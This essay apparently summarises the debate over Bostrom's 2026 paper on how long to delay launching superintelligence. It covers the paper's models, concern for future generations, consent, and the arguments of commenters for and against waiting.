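In the models, the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence is launched. Real treatments would need time for testing and manufacture, as Bostrom says of medicines developed with weaker AI. But even if treatments took ten years to reach people, the best launch delay in the 20% example would lengthen only from eight months to nine, because people would wait the same ten years whenever the launch took place.

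Whether the treatments work matters much more. If a successful launch gave people 60 years of life rather than 1,400, the best delay would be nearly 11 years. Death is also the worst outcome in the models, but several commenters argued that an AI controlled by a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. If that is a serious possibility, even someone who cares only about living people has another reason to wait.

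Medicine might also advance without superintelligence. If ordinary research cut the death rate by 90%, the best delay in the 20% example would rise from eight months to about 24 years. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could justify waiting decades, even before it arrived, if people could see it coming. One reader complained that he models many rates of safety progress but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Others asked why he had not mentioned cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom replied that longevity research had so far been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, though success in either would be a reason to delay superintelligence.

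### What living people want

People alive today care about more than their own years of life. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out in the first comment on LessWrong that they want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. An analysis that counts only existing people can still take these wishes into account.

Bostrom's paper notes that a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers, and he expects these effects roughly to cancel. This may be right for people who are already alive, but descendants who are not yet born cannot die of old age during the wait, so concern for them only favours caution.

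A little concern for future generations changes the advice a great deal. One reader reproduced Bostrom's second model and calculated how long people would wait to launch if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the 20% example, accepting about 1,008 expected years instead of 1,120 would lengthen the delay from eight months to 11 years and reduce the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to 6%. If people were willing to give up half their life expectancy, the delay would be at least 28 years in every case the reader tested.

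Habryka went further and called the view "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for society's decisions. He argued that earlier generations who followed it would have risked extinction for a slim hope of immortality. In Bostrom's first model, a generation should accept a gamble that offers a one in thirty chance of 1,400-year lives and otherwise ends in extinction. An earlier generation that took this gamble would probably have ended humanity. Habryka also imagined everyone becoming infertile but otherwise living happily until death. He was confident that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, even though nobody alive would die sooner.

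Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future, and often leave debts for later generations to pay. Another commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, did not find extinction uniquely bad. This evidence suggests that most people give future generations limited weight, not that they give them none. The reader's calculation suggests that even limited weight could lengthen a delay from months to years.

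### Consent

Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, an omission he considers shockingly elitist. A surgical patient can refuse an operation, but if one country or company launches superintelligence, everyone faces the risk, including people who would have refused it. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he thinks might be too much. He suspects that if most people were offered a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, they would think the offer was crazy.

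Kulveit had similarly complained that the analysis puts a utilitarian planner in charge of the patient's surgery. Bostrom replied that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. He also expected that the actual decision process would be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

A requirement for consent would count against a worldwide ban as well as a launch. Someone with a terminal illness might gladly take the gamble of a launch, and a ban would deny her that choice. But a delay would leave her with the prospects she already had, while a failed launch would impose far more, killing billions of people who would otherwise have lived for decades. A launch is also irreversible, whereas a government can end a delay.

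### Those who welcomed the paper

Several readers thought Bostrom had said something important that others preferred to avoid. One wrote that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people, including LessWrong's own readers and their parents, by holding back medical progress. Another replied that harming someone is different from failing to provide a benefit, as when a scientist retires a year before finding a cure. The first commenter answered that a government that forbids the research is more like someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head.

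The same commenter conceded that the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low, but rejected any moral theory in which 10^23 possible people make everyone now alive negligible. The EA Forum post *Why I Reject the Longtermist Argument Against Accelerating* traces the belief that extinction risk has extraordinary moral weight to Bostrom's 2003 article. Readers who reject that article can use his 2026 paper to argue for developing AI faster.

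A low risk favours speed if only living people count. In every version of the model in the table above, a 5% risk that falls by 10% a year is small enough to justify an immediate launch. Five percent is the median answer in several of the surveys of AI researchers, but a total utilitarian would consider that risk far too high. Two people who agree on the size of the danger and the pace of safety research can therefore disagree about whether to wait.

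Support for moving ahead has continued since then, and some of it doesn't rest on present-day lives. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026), a LessWrong post of 30 November, argues that a pause now would probably end the investment boom that drives AI, and that the boom would be hard to restart. The post describes never developing superintelligence as worse than a moderate existential risk. A total utilitarian could agree, since permanent stagnation counts as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. But this is a reason to avoid a permanent pause, and a total utilitarian who expected development to resume could still accept a delay of decades.
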